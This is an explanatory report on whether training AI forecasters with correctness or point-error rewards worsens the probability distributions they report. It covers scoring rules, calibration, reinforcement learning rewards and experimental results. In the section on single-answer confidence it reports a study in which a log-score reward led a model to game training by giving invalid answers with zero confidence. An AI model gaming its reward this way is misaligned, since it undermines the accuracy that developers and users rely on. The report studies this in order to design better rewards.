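# Does training AI forecasters on point accuracy degrade the distributions they report?

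## What an AI forecaster reports and how forecasts are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now forecast elections, prices and disease outbreaks. A user gives the model a question, often with news articles or past data, and the model writes a prediction. Some developers train models specifically to forecast, and public rankings compare their predictions with each other and with those of human forecasters. Most of this training and ranking concerns either the right answer to a question or the probability that some event will happen. But many users need a full predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible outcomes. It is not obvious whether training a model on the narrower predictions makes its distributions worse.

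Measles cases in the United States, for example, rose unevenly in late 2026. By 3 December the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed 6,943 cases for the year, the highest annual total since 1991 according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). That was 1,761 more than the total four weeks earlier, given in 2 Minute Medicine's *CDC reports 5,182 confirmed measles cases in the United States in 2026* (2026). Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) for 27 November gives successive weekly gains of 426 and 201, and Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) for 4 December gives a gain of 904 over the next nine days.

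Suppose a federal health planner wants to know how many more cases the CDC will add between 3 and 31 December. The CDC assigns each case to a year by the week in which the rash began, so a patient who falls ill in late December may not be added to the 2026 total until January. A good question therefore specifies which report will be used to settle it. A forecaster could express the same belief in four ways, shown below with invented figures.

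| Form of forecast | Answer |
|---|---|
| Single number | 1,800 cases |
| Yes/no probability: 2,400 or more? | 25% |
| Probabilities over options | under 1,000: 10%; 1,000–1,799: 40%; 1,800–2,399: 25%; 2,400 or more: 25% |
| Five quantiles | 10%: 1,000; 25%: 1,400; 50%: 1,800; 75%: 2,400; 90%: 3,400 |

A single number is the easiest forecast to use. About 11% of this year's confirmed patients went to hospital, so a forecast of 1,800 cases implies roughly 200 admissions. But the forecaster could report 1,800 when it is nearly certain or when it is mostly guessing, and the planner would prepare differently for each. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *OpenEstimate*, a benchmark of numerical estimates, where they argue that a point estimate shows whether a guess is close to the truth but not how unsure the model is.

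A threshold question, a yes/no question about whether a quantity will pass one chosen value, suits a planner with a single decision that depends on that value. If 2,400 cases would exhaust her stock of test kits, the 25% chance of passing 2,400 is what she needs. If the stock turns out to be twice as large, that forecast is nearly useless to her. Options cover more of the range, but the top one here has no upper limit, so it includes both 2,500 and 25,000 cases. Quantiles give more detail about high counts. A 90% quantile of 3,400 means that the forecaster gives a 90% chance to a count of 3,400 or fewer, but it doesn't show how high the count could go in the worst tenth of outcomes.

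A more alarmed colleague might agree with the first forecaster on everything up to the 75% quantile but put the 90% quantile at 9,000. Both would give the same single number, the same answer to the threshold question and the same probabilities over the options. Only their quantiles would differ, but the difference is large for a planner. The first forecast implies a one-in-ten chance of more than about 380 admissions, and the colleague's implies the same chance of more than about 1,000.

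### Calibration, sharpness and coverage

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, about a quarter of the events it gives a 25% chance should happen. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so researchers pool many forecasts. They often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group forecasts by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

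For a numerical quantity, calibration belongs to a place on the scale. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) defines calibration at a threshold $z$ as

$$P(Y > z \mid p(z) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $p(z)$ the stated probability that it will exceed $z$. Quantiles have their own version: outcomes should fall at or below the stated 90% quantile nine times in ten. A forecaster can pass at ordinary thresholds and fail badly at the 90% quantile.

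Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of numerical forecasts, uses 90% ranges, which should contain about 90% of the true values. The measles quantiles give an 80% range, from 1,000 to 3,400. A forecaster who knows nothing can still reach 90% coverage by answering "zero to a billion" on nine questions in ten and giving an obviously wrong range on the tenth.

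Forecasts also need sharpness, which is how concentrated the distribution is. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual aim as the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated. They note that a forecaster who always repeats the historical base rate can be calibrated but reveal little about the case at hand.

### The four scores

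A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number that reflects calibration and sharpness together. The useful ones are proper: their expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty when a forecaster reports the distribution $P$ and outcomes follow $Q$. The rule is proper if

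$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. If the CDC adds 2,000 cases, the answer to "2,400 or more?" is no, and a forecast of 25% scores 0.0625. Because the rule is proper, a forecaster that believes the probability is 25% does best to report 25%. It then expects a score of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 if it rounds down to 0% or hedges up to 50%.

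The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Log score} = \ln p(\text{outcome}).$$

A higher log score is better, though many authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel, put a minus sign in front and treat it as a penalty. An outcome of 2,000 falls in the option that got 25%, so the score is $\ln 0.25$, about −1.39. The log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The worst possible Brier score is 1.

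Pinball loss is the score for a single quantile. If $q$ is the stated quantile at level $\tau$ (0.9 for the 90% quantile) and $y$ the outcome, then

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

For a 90% quantile, an outcome one case above the stated value adds nine times as much loss as an outcome one case below it, which makes the true 90% quantile the best report. With 2,000 cases, the five measles quantiles have losses of 100, 150, 100, 100 and 140, an average of 118. The alarmed colleague has the same losses except at the 90% quantile, where a report of 9,000 gives a loss of 700 and raises the average to 230. If the CDC had added 10,000 cases, the colleague's long tail would have scored better at that quantile, with a loss of 900 against 5,940 for the calmer forecast. The two forecasters get the same Brier score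 on the threshold question whatever happens.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution. Write $F(x)$ for the stated probability that the outcome is $x$ or less. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where the term in braces is 1 if the outcome is $x$ or less and 0 otherwise. For any one $x$ the integrand is the Brier score of a threshold question at $x$, so the CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Lower is better, and the units are those of the quantity, here cases. It is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles.

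Five quantiles do not fully determine a distribution. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) collects the same five levels from language models and joins them with straight lines. If we do the same for the measles forecast, with the curve running from 600 to 5,400 cases, an outcome of 2,000 gives a CRPS of 216. The point forecast of 1,800 counts as a distribution with all its probability on one value, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 200. The point forecast scores better on this outcome, but with 3,400 cases it would score worse, 1,600 to 999. Scores are therefore more useful over many questions. If outcomes followed the stated distribution, the full forecast would average about 541 and the point forecast 740.

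### Stated and sampled distributions

There are two ordinary ways to get a distribution out of a language model. The user can request one, and the model writes out probabilities or quantiles, or, in *OpenEstimate*, the parameters of a bell curve or another standard family. This is a stated distribution. Or the user can put the same question many times and collect the answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and normally draws from them at random, so its answers can vary from run to run, and their spread is the sampled distribution. (*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a shortcut: a small predictor that estimates the quantiles of the sampled distribution from the model's internal activity, without drawing the samples.)

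The CRPS works on samples too. For $K$ sampled numbers $x_1,\dots,x_K$, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, use the negative of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |x_k - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_l |x_k - x_l|$$

as a reward. The expression is the average distance from the outcome, less half the average distance between samples. For samples of 3, 4 and 8 and an outcome of 5, an example from their paper, it comes to 2 minus 1.11, or 0.89.

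The distribution a model states can differ greatly from the one it samples from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick option A 70% of the time and option B 30%. It picked A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it wrote 70% and 30%. Describing the distribution only requires writing the right digits, but to sample from it, the model must assign a probability of 0.7 to the letter A when it answers, and being able to write the digits does not make it do so.

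Users also can't easily correct the samples by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. Jang and colleagues calculate that for some targets it would have to be near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also traces the fault to the probabilities before sampling, in a small open model. Given a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model assigned heads a probability of 0.678 before any draw.

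In those tests the model had a known distribution to imitate. Forecasting adds another reason for the two to differ. A model asked the measles question a hundred times may give its best guess each time, with small variations. The spread of its answers then measures how much the best guess varies, which may have little to do with how uncertain the December outcome is.

Neither method is clearly better in general. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with data on human behaviour, reports that most general-purpose models come closer to the human distribution when they state it than when researchers sample it. Xu and colleagues report the opposite for confidence in a single answer, where stated confidence tracks accuracy weakly and does worse than sampling. Stated probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar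 collected probabilities for related events in stock returns and found sets so inconsistent that a bettor could profit from them whatever happened. So a model's answer at 2,400 cases can conflict with its quantiles for the same count, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

### How a model learns from forecasts

Forecast training is part of post-training, which covers all training after a model has learned to predict text. For example, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes/no questions with known answers from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they drew a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. This information cutoff was needed so that the model had to forecast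 the answer instead of reading it in the news. The model wrote a probability $p$ that the answer was yes, and a program returned the reward $-(p-y)^2$, the negative of the Brier score, where $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An answer with no readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward.

Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to adjust the model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one common method, the model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.01, with an average of −0.29, so this step favours 60% and 90%. The best forecast given the evidence may have been 40%, but one outcome isn't enough to tell. It takes thousands of questions for habitual overstatement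 to lose more reward than it gains.

Other teams have changed parts of this method. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model run its own searches during training. They filter out material from after the cutoff and use eight attempts per question. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the negative Brier reward to live questions, whose answers nobody knows when the model responds. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the log score instead.

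### What "training on accuracy" can mean

The phrase covers three procedures, and the suspicion that accuracy training harms distributions takes a different form for each.

A correctness reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. Developers use it widely to train models for mathematics and programming. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write it as

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer} = \text{truth}\}$$

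and object that a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, while an honest refusal earns as little as a wrong answer. On the measles options, the model would name one of the four. Whether it thought that option 40% or 95% likely would not affect the reward. The question to settle is whether such training makes the probabilities over the full set of options worse, compared with the same model before training or with a copy trained on a proper score over all the options. Stated and sampled distributions need separate answers, since the reward acts on the answers a model gives and reaches its written probabilities only indirectly.

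A point-error reward grows as a single predicted number gets closer to the outcome. The version that Park and colleagues examine is

$$R_k = -(x_k - y)^2,$$

calculated for each sampled number $x_k$ on its own. Samples of 3, 4 and 8 with an outcome of 5 earn −4, −1 and −9, and the fact that 8 lies on the other side of the truth from its neighbours counts for nothing. Here the question is whether the sampled distribution becomes narrower than the real uncertainty warrants. Whether the quantiles the model writes on request also deteriorate is a separate matter, because this reward never scores them.

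The remaining procedure, used by Turtel and colleagues and by Afifi and colleagues, applies a proper score, but only to yes/no questions. This is accuracy training only in a loose sense, because the expected reward is highest when the model reports its honest probability rather than a bolder one. But the score doesn't cover the rest of the outcome scale. If the training questions covered every threshold evenly, their Brier scores would add up to the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution. Actual question sets cover thresholds unevenly. Afifi and colleagues keep only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff, which helps avoid questions the crowd has already settled but also removes most questions about remote outcomes. It therefore remains to be tested whether training on middling thresholds improves whole distributions, including their tails, has no effect on them,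 or makes them worse.

Choosing models by binary leaderboards is a fourth, weaker pressure, which affects which models developers keep and users adopt but changes no model directly. Merrill and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks of language-model forecasting report only binary or threshold measures. That is fair for questions about events, but Xu and colleagues list several benchmarks of numerical forecasts that use the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. To judge a binary leaderboard, we therefore need to know whether the model with the best Brier score also has the best CRPS and, if not, how much a user who needs distributions loses by choosing it. If the two rankings differed, that would be a good reason to change the leaderboard, but it would not show that training had made any model's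 distributions worse.

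## What theory says each training reward does to a distribution

If training continued until no change to the model could raise its average reward, the model's forecasts would be the optimum of that reward. A little algebra finds this optimum for each of the three rewards. Real training stops earlier, but the optimum shows which way the reward pushes the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if the honest distribution is its only optimum. If the optimum lies elsewhere, training pushes even an honest forecaster away from its beliefs. If the honest distribution is one of many optima, the reward does not favor it over the others.

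### The correctness reward

Take a question with three options whose true chances $p_k$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model answers by drawing option $k$ with probability $q_k$, and earns 1 if that option happens. Its average reward is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k = 0.5\,q_1 + 0.3\,q_2 + 0.2\,q_3.$$

Moving probability from the second or third option to the first always raises this sum, so the best strategy is to give the first option every time. A model that does this is right 50% of the time, compared with 38% (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) for one that samples in the true proportions.

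The distribution gets worse as the accuracy improves. For several options the Brier score is $\sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the rest. Its average over outcomes is

$$\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The last two terms are the same for every forecast and add up to 0.62 here. The first term is the squared distance between forecast and truth, which is 0 for the honest model and 0.38 for the model that always gives the first option. The expected Brier score is therefore 0.62 for the honest model and 1.00 for the other.

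Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, shows that the correctness reward contains both tendencies. If $q^*$ is the probability of drawing the right answer, then

$$q^* = \tfrac12\Big[1 - \sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2\Big] + \tfrac12 \sum_k q_k^2.$$

The first half is the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. The second is half the chance that two independent samples agree, and it doesn't depend on which answer is right. In the example, the honest model gets 0.19 from each half. The model that always gives the first option gets 0 from the Brier half and 0.5 from agreement, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from repeating one answer. A user could get the same gain without any training by sampling the honest model many times and taking the most frequent answer, which is also right 50% of the time.

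Each training question has a single recorded outcome, so a 0.5 chance here describes a class of questions that the model can't tell apart. Fan imagines a class of problems in which the usual method gives the right answer, A, in 70% of cases, while a subtle condition makes B right in the other 30%. An honest model answers A and B in those proportions. Answering A every time maximises the expected correctness reward, but a model that does this no longer produces the correct B answers from which it might have learned to recognise the condition.

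Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. With such a penalty the optimum is no longer a single answer. In the form given by Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, it is

$$q_k \propto a_k\, e^{r_k/\beta},$$

where $a_k$ is the starting model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ the option's average reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is honest, the example gives these results:

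| Penalty weight | Probabilities | Accuracy of one sample | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50%, 30%, 20% | 38% | 0.62 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 56%, 27%, 17% | 40% | 0.63 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 91%, 7%, 2% | 48% | 0.87 |
| No penalty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage, but also most of the gain in single-sample accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards one answer, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Damani and colleagues did in their experiments.

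The result changes when several answers are certain to be right. If a question asks for any state that will report a measles case in December, a model can spread its answers over twenty correct states or repeat one of them, and it gets a reward of 1 either way. Dymetman shows that a very small penalty then favours the starting model's proportions among the correct answers. But he argues that a real model often can't represent that distribution exactly, and that lowering the penalty will then tend to concentrate the model on a few of the correct answers anyway. Most forecasting questions have only one correct option, and it is uncertain which, so for them the pressure towards a single answer remains.

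The analysis so far covers only sampled answers. A model can instead write a probability for each option and earn 1 if the option with the highest probability happens. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score, and it is proper but not strictly proper. On the example question, forecasts of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (1, 0, 0) all earn 0.5 on average. Correctness training usually constrains written probabilities even less, because the model writes only an answer. It can change those probabilities only through the parameters shared between answering and writing probabilities.

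One possible route runs through the model's reasoning. Damani and colleagues note that their models typically commit to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer they finally write. A model with that habit might also write an overconfident distribution at the end of its reasoning, although nothing in the reward requires it to. (Damani and colleagues' own remedy, which adds a Brier term for the confidence stated in the chosen answer, fixes that one probability but not how the rest divides among the other options.)

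### A correction that follows the Brier score

A small change to the correctness reward removes the pull towards one answer. Let the model draw an option as before, but pay it $y_k - q_k$ instead of $y_k$, so that it earns 1 or 0 for correctness minus the probability it gave to that option. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, adjust the model's parameters in the direction of the reward times $\nabla \log q_k$, the change that would make the drawn option more likely. The program treats the subtracted $q_k$ as a plain number. Averaged over draws, the adjustment is

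$$\sum_k q_k (y_k - q_k)\,\nabla \log q_k = \sum_k (y_k - q_k)\,\nabla q_k = -\tfrac12 \nabla \sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2.$$

The first step uses $q_k \nabla \log q_k = \nabla q_k$, and the second is the chain rule. The result is exactly half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Narrow Decision Models* and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, the developer of the small open model eve-rlcd.

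Under the corrected reward, an honest model in the example earns an average of $p_k - q_k = 0$ on every option, so training does not push its probabilities up or down. If it gave the first option 0.8, that option would earn −0.3 on average and training would lower its probability. Under the plain reward, the first option earns 0.5 on average however much probability it already has. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among listed options, says the plain reward "trains the answer, not the probability". It reports that in each of three runs, the corrected reward gave an expected calibration error 0.006 to 0.029 lower than a supervised loss did, with accuracy differing by less than one percentage point.

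That model computes $q_k$ directly. A chatbot that reasons before answering does not, because the total probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Fan's method estimates this probability from the other attempts in the group. If three of the other seven attempts gave the same answer, the program subtracts 3/7. GRPO then compares each attempt with a group average that includes these estimated penalties. Fan calculates that this comparison brings the agreement term back with weight $1/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ attempts, or one seventh for a group of eight, and gives a correction that removes it.

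### The point-error reward

A single number can't be honest or dishonest about a whole distribution, but the reward decides which feature of the distribution the number should match. For squared error, if $Y$ is the outcome and $\mu$ its mean,

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y),$$

so the best report is the mean. For absolute error, raising $x$ slightly moves it further from every outcome below it and closer to every outcome above it. The expected error therefore changes at the rate

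$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}|x-Y| = P(Y<x) - P(Y>x),$$

which is zero at the median. The measles forecast from the previous section, with its quantiles joined by straight lines, has a median of 1,800 cases and a mean of 2,060. The alarmed colleague has the same median but a mean above 2,900. Under absolute error both should answer 1,800, and the difference in their tails disappears. Under squared error the colleague should give the higher number, but a planner who saw only that number couldn't tell whether it came from a long tail or from a higher forecast all round.

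Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how much a forecaster's ranking can depend on the choice of point-error score. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a statistician, who knew how the data arose and always forecast the true mean, with a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day and an optimist who forecast 5. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist beat her on error relative to the forecast, 0.87 to 0.97. Her best forecast would have been 0.455 times the mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error. The mean and these two multiples of it all summarise the same distribution, so a developer who changes the point-error reward can change a model's answers without changing its underlying distribution.

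None of these scores depends on the forecast's spread. Gneiting proves that a point score suited to, for example, the mean becomes a proper scoring rule for distributions when applied to each distribution's mean. It is not strictly proper, because any two distributions with the same mean get the same score. If a model writes "2,060, with a standard deviation of 50" and the reward depends only on the first number, the model would get the same reward for a standard deviation of 5,000.

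A developer also can't fix this with a separate reward for the stated variance alone. Gneiting explains that a score can reward honest reports of a feature only if, whenever two distributions share a value of that feature, every mixture of them shares it too. Variance doesn't meet this condition. A forecast certain of 0 and a forecast certain of 10 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of the two has variance 25. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes that scoring the mean and the variance together avoids this problem.

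For sampled answers the point-error reward does more than leave the spread free. If the model draws its number $X$ at random, independently of the outcome, then

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (\mathbb{E}X-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

Variance in the samples only adds to the expected squared error. A model that samples from the true distribution has exactly twice the expected squared error of one that always gives the mean, so the reward pushes the samples towards a single point. Gneiting and Raftery classify this score as improper for that reason.

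Absolute error has the same effect, except that the point is the median. If measles cases followed the stated distribution, a model that sampled from it would miss by about 1,081 cases on average, and one that always answered 1,800 would miss by 740. Under the CRPS, the sampling model does better (541 against 740, as before), because the score improves with the distance between samples. A CRPS reward therefore favors spread only up to the amount that the outcomes justify.

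### The proper score on yes/no questions

If the true chance of yes is $p$ and the model reports $q$, its expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest only when $q=p$. Unlike the other two rewards, this one therefore doesn't push reports towards 0% or 100%. Its weakness is that a yes/no question about a quantity tests the distribution at only one point on the scale.

Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. One forecast matches that distribution. A second spreads half its probability evenly over 0 to 50 and the other half evenly over 50 to 500. Both give a 50% chance that the quantity will pass 50.

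| | True distribution | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance above 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Expected Brier score at 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance above 100 | 0% | 44% |
| 90% quantile | 90 | 410 |
| Expected CRPS | 16.7 | 46.3 |

The CRPS figures follow from a formula in Gneiting and Raftery. If $F$ is the true cumulative distribution and $G$ the forecast, the expected CRPS is

$$\int F(1-F)\,dx + \int (F-G)^2\,dx.$$

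The first integral is 100/6, or about 16.7, and no forecast can do better than that. The second is zero for the true distribution. For the other forecast, the second integral is zero between 0 and 50, where that forecast matches the true distribution. It adds 3.3 between 50 and 100 and 26.3 above 100.

A reward based on the threshold of 50 gives these forecasts the same score, so it doesn't push a model from the first to the second. The theory therefore predicts no harm from yes/no training itself, and predicts that the rest of the distribution will depend on what the model had already learned and on how training on one threshold happens to affect others.

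### Whether many thresholds fix the whole distribution

One objection is that nobody trains on only one threshold. Adding a question at a threshold of 100 would reveal the second forecast's error, because its 44% would get an expected Brier score of 0.20, compared with zero for the true probability. Since the CRPS is the Brier score added up over all thresholds, training on enough varied thresholds should teach a model the whole distribution.

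This works when the thresholds cover the range well. If a model learns the right probability at every multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, its cumulative distribution can be wrong by at most 0.1 between neighbouring thresholds, so the second integral is at most 1 and the expected CRPS is at most 17.7. But leaving out the end points can make the score much worse. If the questions run only from 10 to 90, the model can be right on all nine and still place the last tenth of its probability at 10,000, which would raise its expected CRPS to about 116.

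More generally, if the thresholds in the training questions have density $w(z)$, the average reward is the negative of a CRPS that gives weight $w(z)$ to each threshold. The true distribution is the only optimum if $w(z)$ is positive across the whole scale. Where $w(z)$ is zero, the reward doesn't constrain the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that a strictly proper score determines the right forecast only for inputs that occur in the data. A language model's input is the whole prompt, including the threshold. Afifi and colleagues' filter on market prices therefore leaves much of each quantity's tails unconstrained, even if the remaining thresholds look varied.

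Covering the tails isn't quite enough either, because a Brier reward gives little weight to small errors there. Reporting 3% when the true chance is 1% costs an expected 0.0004, the same as reporting 52% when it is 50%. The first error triples the apparent risk of an extreme outcome, which could matter a great deal to the health planner. (A log score charges more for it, so the choice among proper scores matters in practice.)

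People tend to ask whether measles cases will pass 2,400 when that seems neither impossible nor certain, so the choice of threshold itself carries information about the number of cases. A model can learn to use this information, and its probabilities will be right for the questions people actually ask. But if a user asks about twenty thresholds of her own, each one shifts the model's expectation slightly, and the answers may not form one distribution. A developer could avoid this by drawing the training thresholds at random, without regard to the forecast or the outcome.

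The model must then rely mostly on generalisation. A typical training set asks about measles cases at one or two thresholds, an oil price at one, and an election with no threshold at all, so it doesn't cover the full distribution of any single quantity. The model would have to learn from all these questions together how probability falls as a threshold rises, and apply that to a new quantity. It would also have to use what it learned from yes/no questions to report quantiles, which no training question asked for. A model that based all its answers on one coherent internal forecast would do both easily, but the inconsistent probabilities that Andrews and Sarkar found suggest that we can't assume such coherence.

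### Where training starts and how far it goes

Before training on any of these rewards, a language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Minimising this loss maximises the log score, which is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that optimising the log score is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, the most common way to fit a distribution to data. If a passage continues with one word 50% of the time and with two others 30% and 20% of the time, the model does best by giving them those probabilities, for an expected log score of −1.03. Always predicting the first word, the best policy under a correctness reward, gives the other two zero probability, so its expected log score is minus infinity.

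A pretrained model therefore starts with its probabilities spread over the possible continuations, and correctness training begins to concentrate them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the starting model as implicitly encoding a distribution over possible answers, which later training often collapses onto one. This gives some reason to expect sampled distributions to be better before post-training than after. But pretraining teaches a model how often things appear in text. If fifty newspapers repeat one official forecast of measles cases, the model learns that writers often give that number, which is different from learning that it is likely to be right.

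Developers can't use the log score in the same way once a model reasons before it answers. In pretraining, the model computes the probability of the next word directly, but after reasoning, developers must estimate the probability of a final answer from samples. If none of eight attempts gives the right answer, the estimated log score is minus infinity, even though the true probability may be 5%. Fan points out that the log score has no unbiased estimate from a finite number of samples, while the Brier score does.

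The theory also doesn't predict how far a model will have moved by the time training stops. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 150 steps on mathematics problems with a correctness reward. The model moved towards giving one answer to each problem but was still far from the optimum. The accuracy of a single sample rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. At the optimum, sixteen samples would be no better than one, but the trained model still found the right answer at least once in sixteen attempts on 83.6% of the test problems, the same share as before training. On a harder set of competition problems, that share fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

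Details of the algorithm can also change the result. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) examines a training method that combines a reward based on proper scores with an ordinary supervised loss. The method adds random noise to the model's outputs and reduces that noise as training proceeds. It also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which shrinks along with the noise, so the reward term grows and gradually outweighs the supervised one. This effect can't be predicted from the scoring rule alone. Training can also get stuck. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) shows that under a correctness reward, a model that confidently gives a wrong answer may earn zero on every attempt, so nothing pushes it towards a better one.

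The largest gap in the theory is that the calculations above hold the model's information fixed, while training might also teach it to distinguish questions that used to look the same. Suppose it learns enough to find, on each question, an option with a 90% chance of happening, and always gives that option. Its samples are then overconfident, because they put 100% on an option that has a 90% chance. But their expected Brier score is 0.20, far better than the 0.62 of the honest model, which had less information.

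## Experiments that reward only the right answer

The best evidence on how far real training follows the theory comes from experiments in which copies of one model learn from the same data and only the reward differs. Damani and colleagues ran one on which most of the later studies build. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained open model, and trained one copy with a correctness reward. Another copy also wrote a confidence $q$, its probability that its answer was right, and earned

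$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

### Confidence in a single answer

The added Brier term might seem to invite cheating, since a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best confidence to report is $p$, and the expected reward is then

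$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The same holds for any bounded proper score if correctness gets enough weight.

A reward that adds the log score to correctness does not always favor the most likely answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task with truly random outcomes, in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next. The copy trained with the log score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The copy trained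 with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 20,000 trivia questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information to be sure. They trained separate copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. The subjects of the unfamiliar tests below include general knowledge, science and common sense.

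| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trivia: correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trivia: correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
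| Mathematics: correctness + Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

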